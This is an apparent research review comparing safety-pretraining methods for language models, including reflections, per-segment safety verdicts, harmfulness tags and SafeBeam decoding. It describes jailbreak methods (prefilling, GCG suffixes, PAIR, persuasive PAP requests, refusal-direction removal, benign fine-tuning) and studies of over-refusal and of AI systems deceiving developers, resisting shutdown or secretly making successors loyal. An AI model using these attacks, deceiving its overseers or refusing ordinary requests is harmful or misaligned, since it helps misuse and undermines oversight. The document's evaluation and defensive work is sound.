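The filtered model's 4-point lead over the untreated one is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The model with reflections throughout has a much clearer lead. That lead was about as large at 3 billion parameters, where the model scored 66.7% and the untreated one 55.2%.

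The larger models also differed on moral dilemmas that no one had designed around the constitution. In one, an AI system finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The model with reflections throughout chose the risky option 18.2 percentage points less often than the untreated model, compared with 2.2 points at the smaller size. Filtering produced no similar improvement at either size, and the larger filtered model ranked its values much as the untreated one did, with learning and creativity at the top.

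ASR changed less. Minder and colleagues averaged it over eight sets of attacks and counted an attack as successful if any of five answers was harmful. All the models with reflections had a lower ASR than both the untreated and the filtered model. But ASR ranged only from 13.9% to 19.4% across the five smaller models, so reflections lowered it by at most 5.5 points among them. Adding reflections only in the final stage lowered ASR at least as much as adding them throughout, although it did little for the model's values. The confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs.

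Their test of further training is the most similar to the one behind SafeLM's ranking. They trained the finished models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material and then repeated a set of direct harmful requests. ASR rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and including reflections throughout pretraining gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry material kept ASR at about 2% for every model. The advantage in values remained, so the reflections had a lasting effect, but not on the outcome for which Maini and colleagues recommend rephrasing.

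### Changing the reflections one feature at a time

At the smaller size, Minder and colleagues retrained the model with reflections throughout and changed one feature of the design each time.

| Change | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Third person instead of first | Whether the speaker's voice matters | Constitution score close to the untreated model's; slightly more resistant to attacks than that model |
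| Summaries instead of reflections | Whether the comment needs moral content | The same |
| Reflection at the end of the document | Whether position matters | Clearly lower constitution score; marginally higher ASR; slightly fewer risky choices |
| Harmless documents only | Whether comments on harmful text matter | Lower constitution score and higher ASR |
| Harmful documents only | Whether comments on ordinary text matter | Lower constitution score and higher ASR |
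| No loss on harmful documents | Whether the model must learn the harmful text as well as the comment | Constitution score close to the untreated model's; slightly more resistant to attacks than that model |

Except in the first two rows and the last, the comparison is with the standard reflections.

The summaries are the nearest published equivalent to a neutral rewrite. They are short, model-written and about the same documents, but they contain no moral judgement. They left the constitution score almost unchanged, so the moral content seems to account for most of the gain in that score. Summaries also lowered ASR slightly, though, so some of the improvement in ASR may come from training on any clean text that follows the assistant marker.

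Third-person comments discuss the same values as first-person ones, so their effect is surprising if moral content is what matters. Minder and colleagues suggest that the method as a whole works because first-person comments give the future assistant a character to adopt. A simpler possibility is that third-person comments were worse preparation for post-training because the answers there were in the first person. SafeLM's rephrased pages, such as textbook chapters or talks between parent and child, explain harms but mostly don't show an assistant stating its own values.

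Limiting reflections to only harmful or only harmless documents probably halved their number, which may partly explain the weaker results. The classifier's errors also make the comparison less clear, because many of the documents it labeled harmful were harmless. Moving a reflection to the end lets it cover the whole document, so its content may have changed along with its position.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to rephrasing. In that version the model read the harmful text and learned to comment on it, but it never learned to produce the text itself. That might seem ideal, yet the constitution score fell back close to the untreated model's. Together with the main results, this gives all four combinations of two changes:

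| | Learns harmful documents | Doesn't learn harmful documents |
|---|---|---|
| No reflections | 26% | 30% |
| Reflections | 37% | Close to 26% |

Reflections raised the score by 11 points when the model also learned the harmful text, but had no effect or lowered it when the model didn't. If the last figure was exactly 26%, the interaction would be 26 − 30 − 37 + 26 = −15 points. The standard error based only on the number of questions is about 3.5 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the interaction. Chance differences between training runs still could, since the results appear to come from one run per version.

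This result fits the view that a model benefits from learning harmful text together with a judgement on it. It counts somewhat against rephrasing, which supplies a judgement but deletes the harmful text. However, the score measures moral choices, and a model could refuse more reliably without making better moral choices.

### A verdict after every hundred words

In *Beyond Safe Data*, a team at Tsinghua University used much shorter and more frequent comments, in a method called Safety Reflection Pretraining. A program splits each document into segments of up to 100 words, keeping sentences whole where possible. A small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, labels each segment either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. The program inserts this label after the segment, without any explanation or moral argument. After an unsafe segment, it also adds the marker that normally ends a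 text, so that the model learns to stop once it has written something harmful.

The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and added the same verdicts to the answers in post-training. The next table shows the share of answers in which each of three models complied with a harmful request. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The suffix attack uses the GCG algorithm.

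| Verdicts | Prefilling attack | Suffix attack, AdvBench | Suffix attack, DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Pretraining and post-training | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Most of the protection came from the verdicts in post-training, which took far fewer resources to add. With post-training verdicts alone, the prefilling attack still succeeded 17.7% of the time. Adding verdicts in pretraining lowered this to 7.5%. It also helped the model recognise harm, raising the share of unsafe responses it caught from 80.4% to 91.2%, with a few more false alarms.

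The base model's ASR on unfinished harmful passages also fell before any post-training, from 9.9% to 2.9%. This may reflect the fact that a model that stops after its first unsafe segment has less chance to complete a harmful passage, rather than a lower tendency to produce harmful text. ASR fell to 1.0% in a variant that added a short hint about how each segment leads to the next.

The frequency of verdicts had a large effect. In smaller models with 360 million parameters, the prefilling attack succeeded 21.2% of the time with a verdict at least every 100 words, 27.0% with one every 200 and 39.4% with one every 300. The trend isn't perfectly regular, since the attack succeeded 33.0% of the time with one every 1,000 words. A comment that checks the model's own output has to come soon after the harmful words. SafeLM's explanations instead shape what a model has learned about a subject and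 don't interrupt an answer.

Benign fine-tuning again exposes a weakness. After training on GSM8K, the model with verdicts complied with 20.75% of the harmful requests. That fell to zero when the team mixed a few of the model's post-training examples into the mathematics data and started each answer with the marker that opens a verdict. A company that hosts a model can apply both measures, but it can't make people do so once they have downloaded the model.

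The Tsinghua team also compared its model with the released SafeLM. SafeLM had a higher ASR under both attacks, which the team cites as evidence that filtering and rewriting aren't enough. But SafeLM was trained on about six times as many tokens and went through different post-training, and its training data included refusals and moral-education material as well as rephrased pages. With these differences, the comparison can't show what rewriting contributed.

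### Unsafe answers from safe facts

The team built an artificial world called MedSafetyWorld to compare filtering and rewriting under controlled conditions. It contains 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 invented health outcomes, some of them harmful. Fixed rules determine which drugs or pairs of drugs cause which outcomes, and templates turn the rules into sentences.

Whether a statement counts as harmful depends on its direction. "Drug B leads to heart failure" is a legitimate warning about a side effect, but "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" counts as harmful because it answers the question of someone who wants to cause heart failure. Statements about safe outcomes are acceptable in both directions.

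The team pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of these sentences, then post-trained every model to answer legitimate questions and refuse harmful ones. All of the models refused direct harmful requests, so the team attacked them by either writing the opening of the answer for the model or training the model further on harmless questions. An attack succeeded only if the model named a drug that caused the outcome.

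| Treatment of the pretraining data | ASR with a prewritten opening | ASR after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering: remove harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewriting: restate them with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Filtering plus safety verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |
| Stricter filtering: remove every mention of a harmful outcome | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The filtered model had never read a harmful statement, yet it often gave the harmful answer under attack. It could do this by combining a side-effect warning that drug B leads to heart failure with what it had learned from safe examples about how to go from an outcome back to a drug. The task may be easier than real cases, since the corpus also included sentences that mentioned some drugs and outcomes together without stating which caused which.

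Stricter filtering stopped this, but it also cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%, because the model had not learned about side effects. The model with verdicts scored 75.0%. It needed the verdicts in pretraining, because when they were added only in post-training, an attacker who began the answer with a false "Safe" verdict succeeded 44.2% of the time.

In MedSafetyWorld, rewriting did worse than plain filtering by 12 points under the first attack and 19 under the second. In SafeLM, adding rephrased pages to a filtered corpus improved safety. The most likely reason for the difference is that a MedSafetyWorld attack works only if the model knows the right drug, and a rewritten statement still connects the drug with the outcome, however strongly it condemns the act. Most requests in SafeLM's tests don't depend on such a fact, so explaining the harm can make the model less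 likely to help without giving an attacker anything useful.

The rewriting in MedSafetyWorld was also much cruder than SafeLM's. It used a template to label the outcome as dangerous behaviour, whereas SafeLM used Llama 3.1-8B to write varied explanations in a dozen formats. A 135-million-parameter model might not have learned much from richer explanations anyway. The experiment shows that a warning can fail to offset the knowledge that comes with it, but not how often this happens with real web pages.

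### From comments back to rewritten pages

MedSafetyWorld supports Maini and colleagues' decision not to rephrase pages with scores of 4 and 5. Rephrasing that keeps a page's facts is fairly safe when the page contains a stereotype or a brief mention of self-harm. It is riskier when the facts themselves are dangerous, as in a recipe for a poison, because an added explanation of why poisoning is wrong would leave the recipe intact.

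In the experiments with reflections, summaries of the same documents did much less for the model's values, so the moral explanation in a rephrased page plausibly has an effect of its own. But the reflections and summaries added about half a percent to the training text, whereas SafeLM's rephrased dataset could fill a sixth of a training run. Better prose could matter a good deal in that much text, even if it hardly matters at half a percent.

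Adding reflections to harmful pages also can't show what happens when the original text is removed. A model trained on pages with reflections learns how hateful text is written and how the assistant would judge it, while a model trained on rephrased pages learns only the judgement and a cleaned-up account. Masking the loss on harmful documents comes closer to rephrasing, but the original text still serves as context for the reflection. A direct comparison would need to apply both treatments to the same pages.

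Such a comparison is practical at small scale. Minder and colleagues needed 790 GPU-hours to pretrain a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. At that rate, it would take about 3,200 GPU-hours, or less than two days on the team's 80 GPUs, to train four models: one without the harmful pages, one with neutral rewrites, one with moral rewrites and one with commented originals. Generating the rewrites would probably take more compute than generating the team's 10 million short reflections for this model size, which took about 2,600 GPU-hours, because each rewrite would be a full page. Researchers would then need to test the models after benign fine-tuning, where SafeLM's versions differed most.

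## Refusal dialogues and moral-education texts

In the published ablation of SafeLM, refusal dialogues lowered the attack success rate (ASR) after benign fine-tuning by 8.5 points, and the moral-education texts rewritten from them lowered it by another 5.1 points. The model could have become better at recognising harmful requests, or more likely to refuse requests in general, including harmless ones.

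### What a refusal dialogue can teach

A model could learn the form of a polite refusal from the RefuseWeb dialogues. It could also learn which requests are harmful, because every dialogue pairs a request with the reason for declining it. Or it could learn only that one speaker refuses whatever the other asks for. Each lesson would lower ASR, but the three should affect results on other tests differently.

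| What the model learns | Harmless requests that sound harmful | Unfinished harmful passages |
|---|---|---|
| The form of a refusal | Little change | Little change |
| Which requests are harmful | Same number of refusals or fewer | Possibly fewer harmful continuations |
| A general tendency to decline | More refusals | Little change |

The refusal dialogues that Maini and colleagues generated could teach a model to refuse whenever a conversation touches on a sensitive subject. The researchers asked for requests about harassment, hacking, fraud, disinformation, sexual content, privacy and similar subjects, and required every dialogue to contain a refusal. Their prompt produces no dialogues in which someone asks a harmless question about one of these subjects and gets an answer. The rest of the corpus does contain answered questions, but those from StackOverflow are about programming.

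Some of the source pages, which all had safety scores of 4 or 5, were probably harmless too. When Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 recheck documents that SafeLM's embedding classifier had scored 4, it gave 98% of them a lower score. They used a different corpus and only one of SafeLM's two classifiers, but adding the other can only raise a page's score. Chemical safety sheets were among the typical false alarms. To turn one into a refusal dialogue, a model must either invent a harmful request or show an assistant declining a reasonable one. Training on dialogues that decline reasonable requests could explain why SafeLM refused to design a diaper advertisement, although its instruction tuning could also be responsible.

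### Articles made from the same dialogues

Maini and colleagues told the model writing the moral-education texts to focus on the ethical principle "rather than the specific request/refusal exchange". An article based on a dialogue about phishing would describe the harm and the reason for avoiding it, but leave out the request and the reply.

The two datasets therefore share much of their reasoning, and the main difference is that only the dialogues show someone declining. The SafeLM series has no model trained on the articles without the dialogues, which would show how much that difference matters. If that model's ASR fell about as far as with the dialogues, most of the benefit would come from learning about harms, and practice in refusing would add little. The two models would need the same number of safety tokens, because an article and the dialogue behind it can differ in length. Maini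 and colleagues discuss over-refusal only for safety pretraining as a whole, so their results don't show whether either dataset contributes to it.

An experiment by Minder and colleagues suggests that refusal and moral judgement are partly separate. They estimated a "refusal direction" in each of their 3-billion-parameter models by comparing the model's internal activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then altered its parameters to remove that direction. All the models became much easier to attack, and those trained with reflections lost the most resistance. But the models trained on reflections throughout pretraining still made better moral choices than the others. By analogy, moral-education texts could improve a model's judgement without making its refusals harder to remove.

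Maini and colleagues suggest that moral education makes SafeLM internalise ethical principles. Minder and colleagues' constitution questions come closest to testing this directly. SafeLM scored lowest in the comparison, but this is weak evidence against the claim because the questions follow a constitution that SafeLM never trained on, and several other models of the same size also scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

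### Telling better recognition from more refusing

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, offers a way to separate the two explanations. Suppose a model rates how harmful each request seems and refuses anything above a threshold. Better recognition moves the ratings of harmful and harmless requests further apart. Greater caution lowers the threshold and leaves the ratings as they were. The standard measure of recognition is:

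d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The models in this table are invented.

| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new data | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| More cautious | 92% | 24% | 2.1 |
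| Better at recognising harm | 92% | 10% | 2.7 |

If every harmful request that the model doesn't refuse gets a harmful answer, the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 20% to 8% in both changed models. Only refusals of harmless requests distinguish the two changes. Those requests have to resemble the harmful ones, because a cautious model could answer every question about gardening and still refuse every question about medicines.

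Over-refusal could also make safety training look more durable than it is. If mathematics training gradually makes models more likely to comply, a model that starts out refusing too much would keep a low ASR for longer, even if it recognised harm no better than other models. To rule this out for the SafeLM series, a team would have to measure every model's over-refusal before and after the mathematics training.

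### Conflicting results on over-refusal

Two teams have measured over-refusal in SafeLM and reached results that seem to conflict.

| | Maini and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 300 from PHTest | 962 from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Counted as over-refusal | Partial and full refusals | Direct and indirect refusals |
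| Compared with | A model with standard pretraining and the same kind of safety tuning | Models with different pretraining and different tuning |
| Result | No apparent cost, perhaps a benefit | 33.2% for SafeLM, 13.6% to 17.2% for the team's own variants |

All three test sets consist of harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects or use alarming words. Maini and colleagues instruct their judge to count an answer as a partial refusal if, for example, it calls killing time at the airport unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time. Minder and colleagues' judge has no category for partial refusals, so it might classify the same answer differently. Minder and colleagues also average the rates from their two test sets, which gives the 214 XSTest requests as much weight as the 962 from OR-Bench.

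The type of comparison probably matters more than these details. Maini and colleagues asked whether, after safety tuning, a safety-pretrained model refuses more harmless requests than a model with standard pretraining. Minder and colleagues measured how often the finished SafeLM refuses such requests. If the tuning alone makes any model refuse about a third of them, SafeLM could refuse 33.2% even if its pretraining added nothing.

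The PHTest sample could also have been too small to detect a moderate increase in refusals. If two models each answer 300 requests and refuse about a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a true increase of 5 points could easily go undetected.

### The same base model with different instruction tuning

Minder and colleagues also applied their own instruction tuning to SafeLM's base model. Over-refusal fell from 33.2% to 17.3%. With more than 1,000 requests, the standard error of that 15.9-point drop is only about 2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. ASR rose, but they don't give either value in the paper's text. With its original tuning, SafeLM had a lower ASR than any of the reflection variants. The standard variant was one of five models with ASRs between 13.9% and 19.4%, so the ASR of SafeLM with its original tuning must have been below 19.4%.

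These figures come from a harder test than the one in SafeLM's own ablation, because they average direct requests with much stronger attacks. Against Minder and colleagues' larger models, direct requests from AdvBench succeeded less than 1% of the time, while PAIR, in which another language model rewrites each request up to 12 times, succeeded 45% of the time. The average depends mostly on the strongest attacks, so the rise in SafeLM's ASR doesn't necessarily mean that the model began to comply with direct harmful requests.

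The amount of safety data probably doesn't explain the change, because safety examples make up about 10% of both tuning sets and come from the same two collections. The sets differ in their general conversations and in their answers, since Minder and colleagues had a language model rewrite every answer in their character's voice. When they tuned their own 1.7-billion-parameter models on the original answers to the same prompts, ASRs were 35.1% to 43.7%. Rewriting the answers therefore lowered ASR by at least 15 points in those models, with no change to pretraining.

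SafeLM's pretraining therefore seems to explain little of its over-refusal. With the new tuning, SafeLM's over-refusal rate was 17.3%, almost the same as the highest rate among the reflection variants, none of which had trained on RefuseWeb. Most of the excess came either from SafeLM's original tuning or from an interaction between that tuning and the pretraining.

It is also harder to attribute SafeLM's low ASR straight after tuning to its pretraining. The original tuning produced both fewer successful attacks and more refusals of harmless requests, as a lower threshold for refusing would. This is less of a problem for the SafeLM ablation, because its untagged models all had the same tuning. The ablation's fall in ASR from 38.8% to 20.0% is still evidence that the pretraining data helped, but the fall might be larger or smaller with other tuning. The retest can't show whether it would be,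 because it didn't include benign fine-tuning.

The new tuning also favored models trained on reflections. Minder and colleagues designed it to match their reflections, and in one of their larger models the matched answers cut ASR from 39% to 12%. SafeLM's base model was not trained on those reflections, so tuning it on answers written in the style of RefuseWeb might have brought out more of what it had learned. A fair test would also require a second base model, trained on the same corpus without the safety data.

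| Pretraining | SafeLM's original tuning | Minder and colleagues' tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 33.2% over-refusal, lower ASR | 17.3% over-refusal, higher ASR |
| Same corpus without safety data | Missing | Missing |

Which project's model is safer also depends on tuning. In a preliminary post about their smaller models, Minder and colleagues reported that their reflection model was about as safe as SafeLM, or safer, after their own tuning. After tuning on more ordinary data, it was slightly less safe than SafeLM, which had trained on several times as many tokens.

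SafeLM's main weakness in that early comparison was PAP, a set of harmful requests in persuasive wording, many of them presented as educational. Minder and colleagues suspect that rephrasing harmful pages as lessons taught SafeLM to treat an educational framing as a sign of safety. The moral-education texts could have contributed, since they also imitate educational websites and come from the most harmful pages. Comparing PAP results for SafeLM models trained with and without each dataset would test this. The comparison would need more requests than the 50 in the team's full paper, because with 50, each request changes the result by two percentage points.

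### Refusal rationales in place of reflections

Minder and colleagues also tested refusal text directly in pretraining. In one variant of their smaller model, they replaced the standard reflections with first-person explanations of why the assistant would refuse, and changed nothing else. Compared with the standard reflections, these explanations led to fewer risky choices in dilemmas about AI behaviour, but also to a lower score on the constitution questions and a higher ASR.

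The higher ASR is surprising because the rationales describe refusal. One possible reason is that a rationale concerns a single decision, whereas a reflection explains values that apply to many decisions, including how to answer an unfamiliar attack. Another is that the post-training answers matched the rationales less well because they were written in the style of the standard reflections. The improvement on the dilemmas may be due to chance, since the five main versions at this model size differed by only about 4 points on that test and showed no clear pattern.

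The variant is also relevant to the worry that refusal text in pretraining makes a model refuse everything. About half of its rationales accompanied documents that the classifier had rated harmless, yet its over-refusal rate was within the 13.6% to 17.2% range of all the reflection variants. RefuseWeb might still have a different effect, because its dialogues contain a request and a reply, like conversations with a finished assistant, while the rationales are comments on web pages.

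### Adding good examples compared with removing bad ones

SafeLM's ablation doesn't compare adding good examples with removing bad ones, because every model trained on refusal dialogues was also trained on filtered data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for a different kind of behaviour, misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. They hypothesised that a model learns how to behave partly from the text about AI in its training data.

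They tested models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and a further 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. There were four main versions:

- The unfiltered model trained on the corpus as it was.
- For the filtered model, a list of terms removed most text about AI, including stories about evil machines. This took out 9.3% of the web text, and the team repeated some of the remaining text to fill the gap.
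- Two further models trained on the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% synthetic text. In one, the synthetic documents showed AI systems making the misaligned choice. In the other, they showed AI systems making the aligned choice and explained why the system had rejected the alternative.

Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI system is designing its own successor and can either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the current system. The team wrote thousands of synthetic documents for each of 2,671 questions, in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. It wrote none for another 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook on AI safety. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

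| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned examples | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with aligned examples | 9% | 6% |

On the questions with matching documents, filtering lowered the rate by 14 points (first row versus second), and adding aligned examples lowered it by 36 points (first row versus last). Tice and colleagues also trained a model on filtered data with aligned examples, and it performed about as well as the one with aligned examples alone. Filtering therefore added little or nothing when the model already had aligned examples. If both models with aligned examples had a rate of exactly 9%, the interaction would be 9 − 31 − 9 + 45 = 14 points, so the effects of the two changes would largely overlap.

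SafeLM lacks a control like the model trained on misaligned examples. That model was trained on about as much synthetic text as the model with aligned examples, covering similar situations, but it chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, compared with 9% for the aligned-examples model. The amount of synthetic text can't explain this gap, so the behaviour shown in the documents must matter. A similar control for RefuseWeb would keep the subjects and the amount of dialogue the same, but have the second speaker discuss them without refusing.

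The experiment favours adding good examples over removing bad ones, though less strongly than the figures suggest. The filter deleted nearly all discussion of AI, favourable and unfavourable, so the experiment didn't test removing bad examples alone. The synthetic documents also closely resembled the test, with around 2,800 aligned examples for each matching question. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the model hadn't just memorised particular answers, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-choice format. Random choice would give 50%, so the unfiltered model had little overall preference to begin with.

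The difference lasted through post-training, in which every model received the same supervised tuning followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with aligned examples. The model pretrained on misaligned examples ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues connect this with the finding that toxic forum text can make later detoxification easier. Adding synthetic examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and the method lowered average accuracy on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 points.

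These results concern an AI system's own actions, while SafeLM's ASR concerns whether a model helps a user do harm. A model could refuse to deceive its developers and still write a phishing email on request. Tice and colleagues' post-training included about 150,000 safety examples, mostly about misuse and drawn partly from the same two collections that SafeLM used. After this training, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action in a third of cases, and the model with aligned examples was slightly worse than before post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the two kinds of safety data. In these experiments, training a model to refuse harmful requests thus did little to improve its own conduct. Training on examples of good conduct may do equally little to make a model refuse harmful requests.

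## Harmfulness tags and tag-guided decoding

Before SafeLM, developers had tried marking harmful text and leaving it in the corpus. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" label in front of every sentence of their training text, then prompted the finished model with the "good" label so that it would write the kind of text that followed that label in training. They reasoned that a model can learn from undesirable text without imitating it if labels distinguish it from desirable text.

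### Good and bad labels

For their main experiment, Korbak and colleagues used the Detoxify classifier to rate each sentence for toxicity. They labelled sentences above a threshold "bad" and the rest "good". Labelling each sentence worked much better than labelling whole documents. The model learned to predict labels and text together. To generate text, the team supplied a "good" label and let the model continue from there. According to a later thesis on the same work, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the team also set the probability of both labels to zero during generation, so the model couldn't switch to "bad" partway through.

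The models had only 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Estimating compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, one SafeLM-sized run takes about 2,500 times as much. Across 4,096 generated samples, average toxicity was 0.0141 for the model with standard pretraining and 0.0011 for the model trained with labels, a 13-fold reduction. Detoxify both assigned the labels and scored the results, so part of the measured reduction may reflect toxicity that remains but that Detoxify can't detect.

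Korbak and colleagues compared labels with filtering on the same pool of documents. Their filter removed the documents with the worst average scores, and they repeated the remaining ones to keep the number of training tokens equal. They tested for toxicity, leaks of personal information, and Python code that breaks a style guide. Filtering came first or second on all three, behind labels on toxicity but ahead of them on code style. But for personal information and code, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method, measured by how far the model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model.

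The comparison also changed the unit of selection, from whole documents for the filter to sentences or lines for the labels, so a clean sentence on a toxic page counted as good text only in the labelled version. The experiment measured what a model writes unprompted or in reply to provocative prompts. It didn't include refusal training or harmful requests, so it supports labelling as a way to control a model's output but doesn't show whether labels help refusals survive fine-tuning.

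### From labels to tags

SafeLM's harmfulness tag differs from these labels in where it appears and what it is for.

| | Korbak and colleagues | SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| Text that gets a marker | Every sentence or line | Unsafe text only |
| Position | In front of the sentence or line | Before random words, with a 5% chance for each |
| Use in generation | The developer supplies "good" and the model continues | The model predicts the tag, and SafeBeam drops candidates likely to lead to it |

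The thesis suggests that labelling all the training text made Korbak's models seem less capable, because ordinary text has no labels and so was unlike what they were trained on. SafeLM avoids this problem because its safe text contains no tags.

The insertion rule determines what the tag's probability means. Let q be the probability, judging from the text so far, that the current passage is one that the scoring step marked unsafe. Before each new word, an ideal predictor would give:

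probability that the tag comes next = 0.05 × q

The tag's probability therefore acts as a harm classifier built into the language model, with scores from 0 to 5% instead of 0 to 100%. Reading it takes no extra computation, because the model already calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

However, the rule also gives the model an easy way to predict tags without judging the content. The first tag in an unsafe passage appears after about 20 words on average. From then on, that tag proves the passage is unsafe, because safe text never has one. In a 1,000-word unsafe passage, the model has to recognise harm from the words themselves only in roughly the first 2% of the text.

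The absence of tags is also evidence that a passage is safe. An unsafe passage has only a 0.6% chance (0.95 to the power of 100) of running for 100 words without a tag. If the content alone makes a passage 90% likely to be unsafe, an ideal predictor would lower that to about 5% after 100 words without a tag, and the probability of a tag coming next would fall from 4.5% to 0.25%. A model's own answer normally contains no tags, so the warning signal should fade as the answer gets longer, and a fixed alarm threshold would stop working. SafeBeam is less vulnerable because it only compares candidates with one another, and candidates that share most of their history lose about the same amount of signal. A real model with 1.7 billion parameters may follow this arithmetic only loosely.

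### One step of SafeBeam

In ordinary sampling, a model picks each new token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. Beam search is more systematic. It keeps several partial answers, called beams, extends each one in several ways and retains the most likely results. SafeBeam adds a check on the tag:

1. Extend every beam with each of its most likely next tokens.
2. For each extended candidate, calculate the probability that the tag would come next.
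3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Of the rest, keep the most likely ones as the new beams.

Sam and colleagues use the settings of the original SafeLM tests, with ten beams and up to 256 generated tokens. For ordinary sampling, they choose among the ten most likely tokens at each step and average the results over five answers.

The next example uses invented probabilities and keeps one beam for simplicity. A user has asked how to get into a neighbour's email account, and the answer so far is "You should".

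| Next word | Likelihood of the candidate | Probability that the tag comes next | What SafeBeam does |
|---|---|---|---|
| guess | 40% | 4.1% | Discards it |
| first | 30% | 2.9% | Discards it |
| ask | 20% | 0.6% | Keeps it |
| never | 8% | 0.9% | Passes it over, because "ask" is more likely |

Ordinary beam search would continue with "guess". SafeBeam continues with "ask", which could lead to "ask your neighbour for permission".

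SafeBeam has no threshold for acceptable risk. If the four candidates had tag probabilities of 4.9%, 4.8%, 4.7% and 4.6%, it would keep two of them, although all four almost certainly belong to a harmful answer. It would also discard half the candidates in a harmless answer about baking bread because of tiny differences in risk. It can steer a model towards the least risky continuation available, but it can't produce a refusal unless one is among the candidates.

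The published procedure also has a gap. It never inserts two tags in a row, so a candidate that has just produced the tag has almost no chance of producing another and should pass the check. Sam and colleagues handle this by ending the answer when the tag appears, which they call a short circuit. They suggest that a company running the model could replace such an answer with a standard refusal. Since the harmfulness judge counts very short or vague answers as safe, a short circuit probably lowers the attack success rate (ASR), but if the request was harmless, the user gets no answer.

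SafeBeam also needs much more computation than sampling. With ten beams and, say, ten extensions of each, the model evaluates 100 candidates per token, compared with one for ordinary sampling.

### How much of the fall to 8% depends on SafeBeam

In the step-by-step series, adding tags coincided with a fall in ASR from 20.0% to about 8%, but Maini and colleagues' main results show that the decoding method also changed.

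| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, unfinished harmful passages | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The headline figure of about 8% was measured with SafeBeam. So was the 11% ASR that the paper's text gives for the safety-pretrained base model, which has an ASR of 28.8% under ordinary decoding. The other models in the step-by-step series have no tags, so their figures can't have come from SafeBeam.

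The paper also gives inconsistent ASR figures for the starting point, the model with rephrasing, refusals and moral education. The text gives 20.0%, but the last bar of the ablation chart shows 23.0%. If the chart is right, moral education lowered ASR by 2.1 points instead of 5.1, which further weakens the claim that it brings the largest gain. The last step would then have lowered ASR by 14.7 points (23.0 − 8.3) instead of the 11.6 calculated from the text.

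How much of that 14.7-point improvement would remain under ordinary sampling depends on whether the "safety pretraining" column describes the tagged or the untagged model. Its 23.0% exactly matches the last bar of the ablation chart, which suggests that it describes the untagged model. In that case, the paper has no result for a tagged model under ordinary sampling, and the improvement can't be divided between tagging and decoding. But the column's label suggests that the model with SafeBeam differs only in its decoding, which would mean that both models are tagged. If so, SafeBeam accounts for all 14.7 points, and tagging without it brought no improvement over the untagged model.

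Neither reading provides evidence that any of the last step's reduction would remain without SafeBeam. Of the drop from 38.8% to 8.3%, 15.8 points occur under ordinary sampling, and the other 14.7 points (48% of the drop) appear only with SafeBeam.

The follow-up by Sam and colleagues doesn't resolve this either, because one of its two settings uses both tags and SafeBeam and the other uses neither. They do have some evidence that tags affect the model itself. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, were best at telling safe pages from unsafe ones in models trained with tags from the start. Such a model represents the difference between safe and harmful text more distinctly, but its output might not reflect that difference unless the decoding method uses it.

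### What else could have lowered ASR in the last step

Even the part of the reduction in ASR that appears only with SafeBeam may not be due to the tag, because beam search and ordinary sampling treat uncertain answers differently. Suppose that, for every harmful request, a model starts by refusing 77% of the time and complying 23% of the time, so its ASR under ordinary sampling is 23%. A search for the most likely answer might choose the refusal every time and reduce ASR to zero without using the tag. If the model instead always complied with 23% of the requests and always refused the rest, the same search would leave ASR at 23%. The average over five samples would be about the same in both cases, but the individual answers could show which one applies.

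The harmful text added back with the tags could matter too. In the experiments with toxic forum text, a model trained on more of it responded better to steering, and SafeBeam also steers a model as it writes. The benefit might therefore come from combining the harmful text with SafeBeam, in which case any reliable signal of harm could replace the tag.

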